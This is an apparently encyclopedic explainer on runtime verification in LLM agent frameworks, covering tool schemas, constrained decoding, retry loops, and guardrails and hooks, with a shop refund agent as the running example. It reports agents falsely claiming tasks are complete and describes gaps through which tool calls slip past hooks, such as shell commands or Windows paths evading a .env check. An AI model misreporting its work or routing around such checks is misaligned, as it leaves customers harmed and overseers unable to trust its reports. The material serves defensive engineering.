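# Verification of outputs and actions in LLM agent frameworks

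## What an agent does and what there is to check

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses a step and uses the result to choose the next one. The model itself only produces text. It acts through tools, which are ordinary functions that the surrounding program runs at the model's request, for example to search a database or move money. An agent framework is the library or software development kit (SDK) that runs this cycle, passes the model's requests to the functions and keeps the history of the run. Verification means checking, while the agent runs, whether a requested call, its effect or the finished work meets a stated requirement.

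An online shop's support agent might, for example, have three tools. `lookup_order` takes an order number and returns the order's details. `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount and requests the refund from the shop's payment provider. `send_email` takes an address and a message and sends the message to that address. A customer writes that the $149 headphones in order 4471 arrived broken, and asks for a refund and an email confirmation. The shop's policy allows one refund per order, to the buyer, within 30 days of delivery and for no more than the price paid.

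### One turn of the loop

The framework sends the model the customer's message, the developer's instructions and a description of each tool. The model returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names `lookup_order` and gives 4471 as the argument. Nothing outside the program has happened yet. The framework parses the text, finds the function of that name and runs it. The function queries the shop's database and returns the order, which cost $149, was delivered nine days ago and has not been refunded. The framework adds this result to the conversation and calls the model again, which now has the information to request `issue_refund`. The cycle repeats until the model produces a reply without a tool call, which the framework treats as the final answer.

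OpenAI's *Running agents*, the guide to the loop in the company's SDK, describes the same cycle in five steps, one of which lets the model hand the conversation to another agent. Anthropic's Agent SDK documentation illustrates the cycle with a coding task. Asked to fix failing tests, the model runs them and sees three failures, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests, and then replies that the bug is gone. The loop does not require the model to rerun the tests before reporting success. It ends when a reply contains no tool call, so a false report of a fix would also end it. The other stopping rules are limits. The Python edition of *Running agents* describes an error that the SDK raises when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns, and Anthropic's SDK can also stop a run at a spending cap.

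The framework supplies the loop, the parsing, the history and the limits. The developer writes the tools and the instructions, and supplies everything that depends on the business, such as who may have a refund and what counts as a finished case. For example, Anthropic's SDK can run read-only tools in parallel, but it runs tools that change something one after another. It treats a developer's own tool as the second kind unless the developer marks it read-only. The framework handles `issue_refund` as a name with two arguments, so the developer has to account for the fact that it moves money. Most frameworks let developers do this mainly through hooks (developer code that runs at a fixed point in the loop) and guardrails (checks that can stop or replace an input, an output or a call).

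### Outputs and actions

An output is text or data that the agent gives to someone, and an action is a call that has an effect outside the agent. Not every tool call is an action in this sense, so *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security framework for agents, separates query tools, which only read, from effect tools, which send, modify or pay.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) uses a finer scale. A pure tool only computes from its arguments, a read tool looks at stored data, a write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a destructive tool makes a change that nobody can undo. Whether a tool is destructive depends on its consequences, so sending an email counts because the recipients have read it, even though the tool only adds a message to a mailbox. Refunds are also destructive. A separate flag records whether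 a tool is idempotent, meaning that two calls with the same arguments leave the same state as one, which is true of cancelling an order but not of sending an email.

Whether a repeated refund goes through depends on its amount. According to Stripe's developer guide *Refund and cancel payments*, a shop can issue several refunds against one charge as long as the total stays within the original amount. On a $149 charge, a repeated full refund would therefore fail, but a repeated $74.50 refund would go through and double the payout.

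Outputs and actions can go wrong independently. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support task in which the user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although no connected tool can issue credits. If the agent confirms the credit anyway, its output is false even though it has taken no action. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows the reverse case in a simulated support desk built to test automatic checkers. An agent that refunds the correct amount but skips the required eligibility check gives the same reply as one that performs the check, so a checker that reads only the reply cannot detect the error.

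### Four questions about one refund

To distinguish the possible checks, let *a* be the action the agent requests, *r* the response the tool returns, *S* the state of the world before the action and *S′* the state after it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) uses the same notation. A precondition *P(S)* must be true before *a* may run, and a postcondition *C(S′)* must be true after *a* has succeeded.

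Preconditions and postconditions come from program verification, where every input that satisfies the precondition should lead to an output that satisfies the postcondition (*StateMirror*, 2026). For the refund, *P(S)* could require that order 4471 exists, belongs to the customer who is writing, arrived within the last 30 days and has no earlier refund. *C(S′)* could require that exactly one refund of $149 is recorded against the order. *ToolGate* (2026) attaches such a pair to every tool, but its postcondition constrains the result the tool returns. *C(S′)* is a stronger requirement because it applies to the state of the world.

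**Is the call well formed?** This check compares *a* with the tool's schema, the machine-readable description of its fields and types. Stripe's interface takes the amount as a whole number of cents, so a call with the text "$149" in that field is a fault, and simple code can detect it without any information about the order. The same code would pass a call with the number 149, which is well formed but refunds $1.49 instead of $149.

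**May it run?** Suppose the customer mistypes the order number and the model requests a refund on a stranger's order. The call matches the schema, but *P(S)* is false. Stripe returns money only to the original payment method, so the stranger would receive the refund. No later step is likely to stop it. Mohammadi deliberately made the simulated desk's refund tool pay out even when nobody had checked the order's eligibility, reasoning that a real payment interface does the same. Only the shop has its refund policy, so it has to apply the policy before sending the call, either with a rule or by asking a person.

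**Did it have its effect?** Now the order is correct and the refund is within policy, but the customer has closed the bank account behind the card. The provider accepts the request, but the bank cannot process it and the money goes back to the shop. *C(S′)* is false although every earlier check passed. An action can also do too much. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an approved database update that succeeded but also left behind a notification nobody had approved. A careful postcondition therefore covers both what should have changed and what should have stayed the same.

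**Is the task done?** Finally, suppose the refund arrives and the model replies that it has refunded $149 and sent a confirmation, but the run contains no call to `send_email`. Every call was well formed, permitted and effective, but the customer still lacks the confirmation they asked for.

Agents often report failed tasks as complete. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and counts how often it occurred in published runs of eight model families, from late 2025 and early 2026, on simulated customer-service tasks. False success made up 45% of the failed runs in the airline domain and 47–48% in retail. Most runs did not fail, so this is roughly one run in ten across the two domains. Advani identified the false claims by matching phrases in the closing message, and a human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels on a sample of 200 failures.

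An agent that passes one of these checks can still fail the others. Liao and colleagues therefore treat permission for an action, a successful return from the tool and completion of the task as three distinct states. Conversely, an agent in Mohammadi's refund example can send the right amount to the right account and still break the shop's procedure by skipping the eligibility check.

### Why the response does not settle the state

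The third question is nontrivial because *r* does not always describe *S′* accurately. The standard example is a timeout in which the payment provider receives the request and issues the refund, but the network loses the reply. Wang (2026) explains in *Callability Is Not Operability* why a better model does not help. The agent receives the same observation whether or not the refund took place, so retrying may pay the customer twice, while giving up may leave them without the money. A model can guess which case is more likely, but the conversation does not contain the information needed to tell them apart.

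Wang distinguishes two remedies. One gives the agent more evidence, for instance a query that returns the refund's current status. The other makes the same next step safe in both cases. An idempotency key does this by identifying the request, so that the server carries out repeated copies only once. The agent can then retry without knowing what happened the first time.

A response can also be accurate when it arrives and wrong a week later. According to Stripe, a customer typically sees a refund five to ten business days after the request, and a failed refund can take up to 30 days to come back. If the shop's balance is too low, a card refund waits as "pending". For some payment methods, the status "succeeded" means only that Stripe expects the money to arrive, and the status changes again if the bank returns the funds. The developer has to choose which *C(S′)* to check. Code can confirm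 within seconds that the provider has a refund of $149 on record. Checking whether the customer has received the money takes a separate process that listens for the provider's failure notices, because the agent's run ends long before the money arrives. In the meantime, the agent can truthfully tell the customer that the refund is on its way.

### How a check can be wrong

A check makes a false accept when it passes something wrong and a false reject when it refuses something right. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured both for a program that inspects shell commands before they run. Over 9,930 commands, the program caught 95.8% of the invalid ones, so it falsely accepted 4.2%, and it falsely rejected 10.0% of the valid ones.

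Whether that is good depends on how often the agent errs. If 50 of 1,000 commands are invalid, at these rates the program stops about 48 of them, along with 95 of the 950 valid commands, so about two-thirds of its refusals are mistakes. The model gets each rejection as the tool's result and, as Anthropic notes, typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

Althoubi's program is fixed code, so it always gives the same verdict on the same input. Other checks ask a language model to judge. LangChain's documentation describes rule-based checks as fast, predictable and cheap, but liable to miss nuanced violations. It describes model-based checks as able to catch subtler problems, but slower and more expensive. Rules can also reject valid answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, warns that code-based graders are brittle when a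 valid answer departs from the expected pattern.

The two kinds of checker failed differently on the simulated support desk. Over 400 runs, Mohammadi's rule checker raised no false alarm on the 100 correct ones and found every instance of four types of fault. It missed every instance of the other two types, one of which was an invented promise in the reply to the customer, because none of its eight rules covered them. A mid-sized model, told to check each step, did read the replies, but its verdicts were erratic. Of four invented promises, it flagged one every time and the other three once in 42 cases. A smaller model flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also all 100 correct ones, which shows why a catch rate means very little without the matching rate of false rejects.

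A check can itself fail, for example when the refund rule has to query a policy database that is down. The check then either fails open, which lets the refund go ahead, or fails closed, which blocks it. The choice hardly matters for `lookup_order`. For a payment that nobody can take back, failing closed is usually the better default, though a shop with an unreliable database will then block many legitimate refunds. Developers sometimes make a check fail open by accident, by writing code that catches the error, logs it and carries on.

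### Sandboxing, tracing and benchmark tests

Sandboxing is one of three practices that are easy to confuse with verification. It runs the agent in an isolated environment, such as a container, to limit the damage the agent can do. Anthropic advises developers to use the setting that bypasses permission prompts only in such environments. Isolation works well for an agent that might delete files, but it does much less for the support agent, which needs access to the payment provider. If the container has working credentials for `issue_refund`, it won't stop the agent from issuing a wrong refund.

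Tracing records what happened in a run, including the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results. In the notation above, a trace holds *a* and *r*. Anthropic distinguishes this record from the outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent's last message may say the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A trace is often the best evidence of why a refund went wrong, but recording a call does not prevent it.

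Benchmark tests run before deployment, on tasks that the developer has written and for which the correct final state is known. Live requests have no answer key, so a runtime check has to work out what is required from the order and the policy. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time, according to the same guide. The shop can use such rates to estimate how many failures to expect, but not to predict which customers will be affected. The same checking code can sometimes be used for both benchmarks and live requests. The guide outlines a refund test that checks whether the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and a developer could run much the same query on live cases.

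Researchers use the word "verification" more broadly than this. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and sorted them by whether the check comes before, during or after execution. They judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, though its guarantees so far cover only single steps or short sequences.

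## Checking the form of tool calls and answers

To check the form of a call, a framework needs the tool's schema, which most frameworks derive from ordinary code. For the shop's agent, the developer writes a function and declares a type for each argument:

```python
def issue_refund(order_number: int, amount_cents: int) -> str:
    """Refund an order to the original payment method."""
```

From these declarations the framework generates a schema in JSON Schema, a standard vocabulary for describing data in the text format JSON:

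```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_number": {"type": "integer"},
    "amount_cents": {"type": "integer"}
  },
  "required": ["order_number", "amount_cents"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `required` line makes both fields compulsory, and the line after it forbids any others. The framework sends the schema to the model along with the tool's name and description, and the model replies with arguments as JSON text. A parser turns the text into data, which fails if, say, a bracket is missing. A validator then compares each field with the schema. It would accept the first of these two calls and reject the second:

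```json
{"order_number": 4471, "amount_cents": 14900}
{"order_number": 4471, "amount_cents": "$149", "reason": "arrived broken"}
```

The second call has text where the schema requires a whole number, and it adds a field that the schema does not allow.

The same method works for the agent's final answer. The developer declares a class with typed fields, such as a refund number and a yes-or-no field for the confirmation email, and the model must fill in those fields instead of replying in prose. In Python, developers usually declare such classes with Pydantic, a library for typed data, which OpenAI also supports, according to its *Structured Outputs* guide.

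A schema can be enforced while the model is writing or after it has finished.

### Masking tokens during generation

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as part of a word or a few digits. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program running the model draws one. Constrained decoding intervenes just before the draw. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set it out as a loop:

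1. An engine works out which part of the schema the text has reached so far.
2. It determines which tokens could come next without breaking the schema, and sets the probability of all others to zero. This is the mask.
3. The program draws a token from those that remain and adds it to the text.
4. The loop repeats until the program draws the token that ends the text.

When a mask removes the tokens that the schema doesn't allow at that point, each allowed token *t* gets the new probability *P(t)/Z*, where *P(t)* is the model's original probability for *t* and *Z* is the total original probability of the allowed tokens. For example, after writing `"amount_cents":`, a model might assign a probability of 0.6 to a quotation mark, 0.3 to `149` and 0.1 to `14`. The schema requires an integer, so the mask removes the quotation mark. *Z* is 0.4, and the probability of `149` rises to 0.75.

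The model can no longer write "$149", but it may well write 149 and stop there, which refunds $1.49. A validator that ran afterwards would have rejected "$149" and returned the reason to the model. In this case, the mask has turned an error that code can detect into one that it can't. Geng and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example, in which a model is about to write 89,000, the mask blocks the comma, and the model writes 890000. The mask checks only the next token, so it removes tokens that would immediately break the schema without accounting for what the model might write after the remaining ones.

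Model providers run such engines on their own servers. OpenAI introduced its version in August 2024. Anthropic followed with a beta in November 2025 and general availability in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). Anthropic's *Strict tool use* explains that developers turn the mask on for a tool by adding `strict: true` to its definition. OpenAI also has an older setting called JSON mode, which ensures that the text is valid JSON but not that it matches the schema.

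Developers still need to validate the parts of a schema that the engine does not enforce, although OpenAI tells developers in its guide that they no longer need to validate or retry badly formatted responses. The engine on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model service, does not support minimum and maximum values or limits on text length, so a developer who needs them still has to run a validator. A model can also refuse the request, in which case there is no structured answer to check.

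### How often models comply

Without a mask, compliance depends heavily on the size of the schema. Geng and colleagues tested a small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, on thousands of real schemas, first alone and then with several open-source engines. Guidance did best overall among those engines. They also tested OpenAI's service, which rejects schemas with features it does not support.

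| Schemas | Small model alone | Same model with Guidance | Schemas OpenAI accepted | OpenAI's compliance on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 89% | 100% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 30% | 97% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 69% | 13% | 92% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's engine rejected most large schemas, but its output matched nearly all the ones it accepted. XGrammar, another open-source engine, was more permissive on the official JSON Schema tests. It failed to process a schema in only 3 of the 45 categories, but accepted at least one invalid example in 38. These figures date from early 2025 and the engines may have improved since, but running an ordinary validator after the mask adds very little overhead. The schema for `issue_refund` belongs in the first row, where even the small model mostly succeeded without the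 mask.

Larger open models also benefit. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six of them, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on answers in four formats. A mask raised the share of valid answers from 55.7% to 92.2% across all four formats, and from 65.0% to 96.2% for JSON alone.

The strongest models almost always follow the required format, but they still often fill in wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema to fill in. GPT-5.4 matched the schema in 99.3% of its answers, but only 79.8% of its values were correct, and only 46.9% of its answers were correct in every field. The scoring was harsh, since "United States" counted as wrong where the key had "American". With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scored 86.9%, which still leaves many wrong values in well-formed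 answers. JigsawStack, the company behind the benchmark, also entered its own model, which came sixth.

### Whether format rules harm reasoning

In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a fixed format, and that stricter formats made the reasoning worse still. Will Kurt replied that the study's prompts and schemas had caused the decline. Geng and colleagues then reran three of the disputed tasks with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which had to fill in a reasoning field before an answer field. They tested four engines that enforce a format by masking the tokens that would break it, and none lowered accuracy on any task. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 80.1% without masking to between 81.6% and 83.8% with it.

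Part of the dispute came from confusing the effect of requesting a format with the effect of the mask that enforces it. Lee and colleagues separated the two by keeping the prompt fixed and switching the mask on and off. In the open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Three recent closed models lost almost no accuracy from the request, and some gained.

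*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that the mask does no harm by itself. The argument applies to a model that has finished reasoning and is about to write its answer. Under the mask, the probability of the correct answer is its original probability divided by *Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ*, where each *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step along that answer. No *Z* is larger than 1, so the mask can't lower the probability of the correct answer as long as the schema permits it. In the paper's experiments on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, masked output matched or beat unmasked output with the same prompt and format, with gains of up to 17.4% when the schema also excluded impossible values. Some of this gain came from the scoring, which counted a correct answer in the wrong format as an error.

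The proof holds the reasoning fixed, so it does not cover models that have to reason inside the format, where the largest losses appear. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models hard competition mathematics problems and asked for the whole solution in JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. A prose prompt that asked for the same content lowered Haiku's score only to 80.7%, so the length of the instructions explains little of the loss. On a harder competition, the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a difference of seven questions out of 133.

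Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku 4.5 with JSON. Differences between their schema and Fan's probably explain much of the disagreement. Lee's schema had fields for the reasoning and the answer. Fan's also required the known values, the approach and a verification of each step. Much of Haiku's drop in Fan's test came from answers that hit the length limit.

*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a benchmark of data formats, found that constrained decoding helped weaker models but cut the first-try accuracy of the large model Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%. A drop in a single model could come from the engine or the prompt as easily as from masking in general.

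Fan's most relevant test for agents used forced function calling, which requires the model to reply with a tool call. GPT-4o-mini scored 60% on the mathematics problems when it could write freely and 10% when it had to put its answer straight into a call, because it skipped the working. Letting models reason first and format afterwards recovered 80–87% of the accuracy that the smaller models had lost when answering in JSON. The format requirement should hurt the refund agent less, since it mostly copies two numbers from an order it has just looked up. Lee and colleagues caution against extending their results to function calling, where the schema is part of what makes a call correct. Still, it is sensible to keep tool schemas small and to let the model write or think before it calls.

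### Validating afterwards and asking again

The alternative to a mask is to validate the model's finished output and send any errors back as the next message. This works with any model and any rule that code can express, but each retry requires another request to the model. The main frameworks differ in what they send back and when they stop retrying.

When a tool call fails validation, Pydantic AI, an agent framework from the makers of Pydantic, sends the model a list of the validation errors in place of the tool result and adds "Fix the errors and try again." A developer can also write an output validator, a function that inspects the final answer and can raise a `ModelRetry` exception with a message for the model. According to Pydantic's *Retries*, tool calls and final answers have separate limits of one retry each by default. If the model exceeds a limit, the framework raises an error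 that ends the run unless the developer's code handles it.

The retry limit applies to each tool separately, and the count returns to zero whenever the tool succeeds, so a tool that alternates between failure and success can fail any number of times. A tool timeout also triggers a retry message. This is dangerous for `issue_refund` unless the tool sends an idempotency key, because the refund may already have gone through.

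LangChain's agents use the provider's own schema enforcement where the model supports it. Otherwise they present the answer's schema to the model as a tool and validate what it returns. If validation fails, the agent sends the model the validator's message followed by "Please fix your mistakes." The developer can replace this text, limit retries to certain kinds of error, or switch retries off. With retries off, the error goes straight to the calling program. LangChain's *Structured output* gives no maximum number of retries for this loop, so a developer should set a limit on the whole run. LangChain's chains, which are fixed sequences of steps without an agent loop, have no built-in retry. A developer can add a parser that sends the text to a model for repair. If the text is still invalid after a set number of attempts, LangChain raises the original error.

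LangChain's example shows a weakness of all such loops. A model has to extract a rating from 1 to 5 from the review "Amazing product, 10/10!" It submits 10, receives an error message that the value should be at most 5, and submits 5. That is a fair conversion between scales, but the validator would also have accepted 4 or 1. The error message gives the model the limit it needs to pass the check, but not the correct value.

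CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, runs task guardrails before marking a task complete. A guardrail is either a function or a plain-language instruction that a model applies. CrewAI's *Hallucination Guardrail*, which checks an answer against reference material, returns a verdict and the reasons for any failure. CrewAI passes the reasons back to the agent, which attempts the task again. The default is three retries, according to the developer blog post *CrewAI Built-in retry mechanism* (2026), and CrewAI raises an error if the last one fails. In CrewAI's test file, mirrored on Glama, a guardrail that breaks while evaluating an answer also produces an error instead of letting the answer through.

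When a guardrail rejects an answer in CrewAI, the agent redoes the whole task with its tools available, rather than just correcting the JSON. If the task was to refund a customer and write a summary, rejecting the summary could lead to a second call to `issue_refund`. It is safer to put the refund and the summary in separate tasks.

### Output schemas in the Model Context Protocol

Tool results have a form too, and code that relies on them can break if a field is missing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools that other organisations run. Under MCP, each tool must have an input schema, and output schemas are optional. For a refund tool, the output schema could require a refund number, an amount in cents and a status of "succeeded", "pending" or "failed".

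Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate all inputs and, if a tool has an output schema, to return results that conform to it. Clients only "should" validate those results, which in technical standards means that they may skip the check if there is a good reason. A client that accepts every server's results unchecked can therefore still comply with the standard. The Model Context Protocol (2025) had the same rule. The July 2026 revision lets output schemas use any JSON Schema keyword and describe any JSON value, whereas the older version allowed only objects.

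The protocol also distinguishes errors that a model can probably fix from those it probably can't. If an argument has the wrong format or is out of range, the server reports the error in the tool's result, and clients should pass it to the model so that the model can correct the call. An unknown tool name produces a protocol error instead, which clients don't have to pass on.

Clients often receive no output schema to validate results against. In June 2026, *MCP tool results · server-side field-emission survey* examined the code of 22 servers chosen to show different ways of returning results. None of the tools on GitHub's server declared an output schema. Another server's developers had written schemas, but their own software removed them before they reached the client. In such cases the agent receives plain text, and the client's developer has to write any check of its form.

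### What form cannot catch

Suppose the model requests a $10,000 refund on the $149 headphones:

```json
{"order_number": 4471, "amount_cents": 1000000}
```

Both fields are present and contain whole numbers, so the call matches the schema. Constrained decoding would also have allowed the call, since every digit was a legal token.

A value constraint can block some wrong amounts. If no product in the shop costs more than $500, the developer can add `"maximum": 50000` to the amount field, and the validator will reject the $10,000 refund for any order. But the error message includes the limit, and the model may respond as it did with the product rating and request exactly $500. That call would pass validation, and the customer would receive more than three times what they paid.

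Lowering the maximum to $149 would protect this order but also block a legitimate full refund on a $300 order. The right limit is the price in each order's record, which JSON Schema cannot look up. After each call to `lookup_order`, a developer could generate a new schema that permits only that order's number and caps the refund at its price. This would stop the $500 refund, but only because ordinary code had read the order first, and the limit would be out of date as soon as someone else refunded part of the order.

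## Where frameworks let a developer insert a check

The code that compares a requested refund with the order's record can be very short:

```python
def refund_allowed(order_number, amount_cents, customer_id):
    order = database.get_order(order_number)
    return (order.customer_id == customer_id
            and amount_cents <= order.price_cents)
```

The function checks two of the shop's rules: that the order belongs to the customer and that the refund does not exceed the price. `customer_id` comes from the customer's login, so the model cannot change it.

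A framework can run the developer's code when the customer's message arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, and when the agent has its final answer. `refund_allowed` needs an order number and an amount, which exist only once the model has requested the refund, so it has to run just before the refund tool does. A check on the final answer would run after the refund had been issued.

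The frameworks use different names for these insertion points. OpenAI has guardrails, Anthropic has hooks, Google has callbacks and plugins, and LangChain and Microsoft have middleware. Middleware wraps a step, so a single function can run code before and after it.

### Checks on the request and the final answer

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, an input guardrail is a function that receives the same input as the agent and returns a true-or-false field called `tripwireTriggered`. If the field is true, the SDK raises an error and stops the run. An output guardrail checks the final answer in the same way.

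Developers usually attach these guardrails to individual agents. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, an input guardrail runs only if its agent is the first in the workflow, and an output guardrail runs only if its agent is the last. Suppose the shop splits its agent into a reception agent, which reads the message and hands off the conversation, and a refunds agent, which issues the refund and replies. An input guardrail on the refunds agent would never run, and neither would an output guardrail on the reception agent. OpenAI also lets developers set both kinds on the runner, the object that executes the loop. There they check the initial input and the final output, but still not the tool calls in between.

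Arcjet, a company that sells security checks for agents, gives the example of a team that adds an input guardrail and then asks why the refund tool still ran. The guardrail screened the customer's text, but nothing checked the tool call.

By default, an input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent, which hides the delay when the guardrail has to call its own model. OpenAI warns developers that tools may already have run by the time the guardrail trips. For example, if the guardrail needs three seconds to recognise a fraudulent request, the agent may have looked up the order and issued the refund in that time. The SDK then halts the run, but this does not reverse the payment. Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the agent wait for the guardrail's result, and a few seconds of delay are usually worth it for an agent that can move money.

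Output guardrails always run after the agent has finished, so they can keep a false promise from reaching the customer but can't undo a refund the agent has already issued.

LangChain's agents allow checks at similar points. LangChain's *Guardrails* describes a "before agent" hook, which runs once at the start of each invocation and can end it with a fixed reply, and an "after agent" hook, which can replace the final message. In LangGraph, the lower-level library these agents run on, developers lay out the agent's steps as a graph, so a check can be one of those steps. In Microsoft's *Termination & Guardrails*, one piece of middleware wraps the entire run. It can return its own response without starting the agent, or let the agent finish and then change the response. Microsoft's example cuts off any reply longer than 5,000 characters.

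Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets developers insert checks at more points, but checks at some of the later points can do little. The callback that runs after an agent finishes can add to the answer but can't change it, because the agent may have sent several messages by then. Google's *Types of Callbacks* therefore directs developers to change replies in the callback that runs after each model call. The last callback, which runs after the whole request, is only for cleanup.

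LangChain supplies a ready-made check for personal data. It finds email addresses, credit card numbers and a few other types, and can remove them, mask them, replace them with a code or stop the run. By default, it removes them from the user's messages but does not check the agent's replies or the results of tools. In the shop, if `lookup_order` returned the buyer's email address and the agent repeated it in its answer, the check would not catch it either time. But it would remove an address that the customer typed into the chat before the message reached the model, so the model could use `send_email` only if it got the address from somewhere else.

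A developer can switch on the check for replies and tool results. Since version 1.3.2, LangChain also applies the reply check to text that the agent streams to the user in pieces. It holds back the last 128 characters of each piece so that it can recognise an address split across two pieces. If a custom pattern matches text longer than 128 characters, the start of that text can still leak.

### Checks around a tool call

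In Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, the position just before a tool runs is called `PreToolUse`. Suppose the shop has registered a hook there that calls `refund_allowed`, and the model requests a $10,000 refund on the headphones. Anthropic describes what happens next:

1. The SDK fires the event and collects the hooks registered for it. These can be functions in the developer's program or shell commands in settings files.
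2. It compares each hook's matcher with the name of the tool. A matcher can be a list such as `Write|Edit` or a pattern such as `^mcp__`, which covers every tool whose name starts that way. A hook without a matcher runs for all tools.
3. The matching hooks run in parallel. Each one receives the tool's name and arguments, along with details such as the session's identifier.
4. Each hook returns a decision. `allow` approves the call, `deny` blocks it and can give the model a reason, `ask` puts the question to a person, and `defer` ends the turn so that the application can resume the call later. An empty result, written `{}`, expresses no opinion and leaves the call to the SDK's normal permission rules.
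5. If the decisions differ, `deny` takes priority over `defer`, `defer` over `ask`, and `ask` over `allow`.

Here `refund_allowed` returns false, so the hook returns `deny`, and the refund doesn't run even if another hook approves all of the shop's tools. For a valid $149 refund, the same hook might return `allow` while a second hook returns `ask` for anything over $100, and a person would then decide.

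A hook can also rewrite the arguments, for instance by lowering a refund to the price of the order. Hooks run in parallel and finish in no fixed order, so a hook that checks the amount can't rely on another hook to correct it first. For refunds, denying the call and giving the reason is probably better, because if a hook silently changes $10,000 to $149, the model may still tell the customer that $10,000 is on its way.

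After the tool has run, a `PostToolUse` hook can't undo the call, but it can add a note to the result or replace the result before the model reads it.

The other frameworks offer similar controls. OpenAI's tool guardrails, which developers attach to the tool itself, can allow a call, reject it with a message to the model, or stop the whole run. After the call, they can replace the result. According to Microsoft's *agent middleware*, the company's function middleware can inspect and change both the call and its result, and it can end the tool loop. LangChain's middleware can also wrap tool calls. CrewAI and Strands Agents, AWS's open-source SDK, both have hooks before and after a tool call, and the earlier hook can stop the call. CrewAI's hooks are separate from its task guardrails, which check a finished task.

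In Google's ADK, the callback before a tool call receives the tool, its arguments and the agent's context. It can change the arguments and let the tool run, or skip the tool by returning a Python dictionary, which the model receives as the tool's result. A developer who blocks a refund this way should put a clear error message in the dictionary, since the model has no other sign that the refund didn't happen.

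The ADK and the Claude SDK expect different return values from a check that has no objection. In Python, an ADK callback must return `None` to let the tool run. If the last value returned is `{}`, the ADK skips the tool and gives the model an empty result. In the Claude SDK, a hook with no objection should return `{}`, and returning nothing counts as a hook failure. A developer who moves a check from the Claude SDK to the ADK without changing its return values could therefore block every valid refund.

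### One agent or the whole application

Developers using the ADK must also choose how widely a check applies. A callback belongs to one agent. If the shop later adds a second agent that can issue refunds, the first agent's callback does not cover it. A plugin applies to every agent, model call and tool call that a runner manages. The Python ADK has had plugins since version 1.7.0, and Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents* recommends them for any policy that isn't specific to a single agent.

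Plugins run before the callbacks of individual agents, in the order the developer lists them. Google's *Plugins* explains that once a plugin returns a value, the ADK skips the remaining plugins and the agent's own callback. This can disable a check without any error. Suppose the shop has one plugin that stores the results of `lookup_order` to save time, and another that stops customers from viewing other people's orders. If the storage plugin comes first and already has the order, it returns the stored copy and the privacy check never runs, so the developer has to list the privacy plugin first.

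OpenAI's tool guardrails are attached to the tool and run whichever agent calls it, so the developer doesn't have to decide which agent to protect. Hooks in the Claude SDK can also run inside subagents, which the main agent starts for part of a task. These hooks select tools by matching their names, so the developer has to update the matcher when someone adds or renames a tool.

### Calls that go around a check

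Anthropic's example hook is meant to protect `.env` files, where programs often keep passwords. The hook has the matcher `Write|Edit` and denies any call to those two tools whose file path ends in `/.env`. But the agent can also change the file with a shell command through the Bash tool, and the hook doesn't run on those calls because its matcher doesn't include Bash. The hook also allows writes to Windows paths such as `C:\project\.env`, because it checks for a forward slash before `.env`.

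Adding Bash to the matcher would make the hook run, but the hook would have to determine from a command's text which files it will change. A command can build a file name from several parts or start another program that does the writing. Anthropic refers developers to the sandbox settings for this case because the sandbox restricts the write itself, however the agent phrases the command.

A new tool can bypass existing checks. In the Claude SDK, the Monitor tool runs commands, as Bash does, but hooks with a Bash matcher have covered it only since version 2.1.314 of Claude Code, the program that the SDK runs. These hooks can deny a Monitor command but still cannot approve one. Hooks may also fail to fire when an agent reaches its maximum number of turns, because the session ends first. This matters most for checks on finished work, which should run at that point.

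In OpenAI's SDK, tool guardrails cover functions that the developer defines with the SDK's `tool()`. They don't cover hosted tools, which run on OpenAI's side, or the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and applying changes to files. OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of the guide, adds that they don't cover the handoff of a conversation from one agent to another, and that an agent used as a tool has no setting for them. Arcjet, which reviewed OpenAI's documentation in September 2026, found that developers can also attach tool guardrails to tools from local MCP servers, but not to hosted MCP tools.

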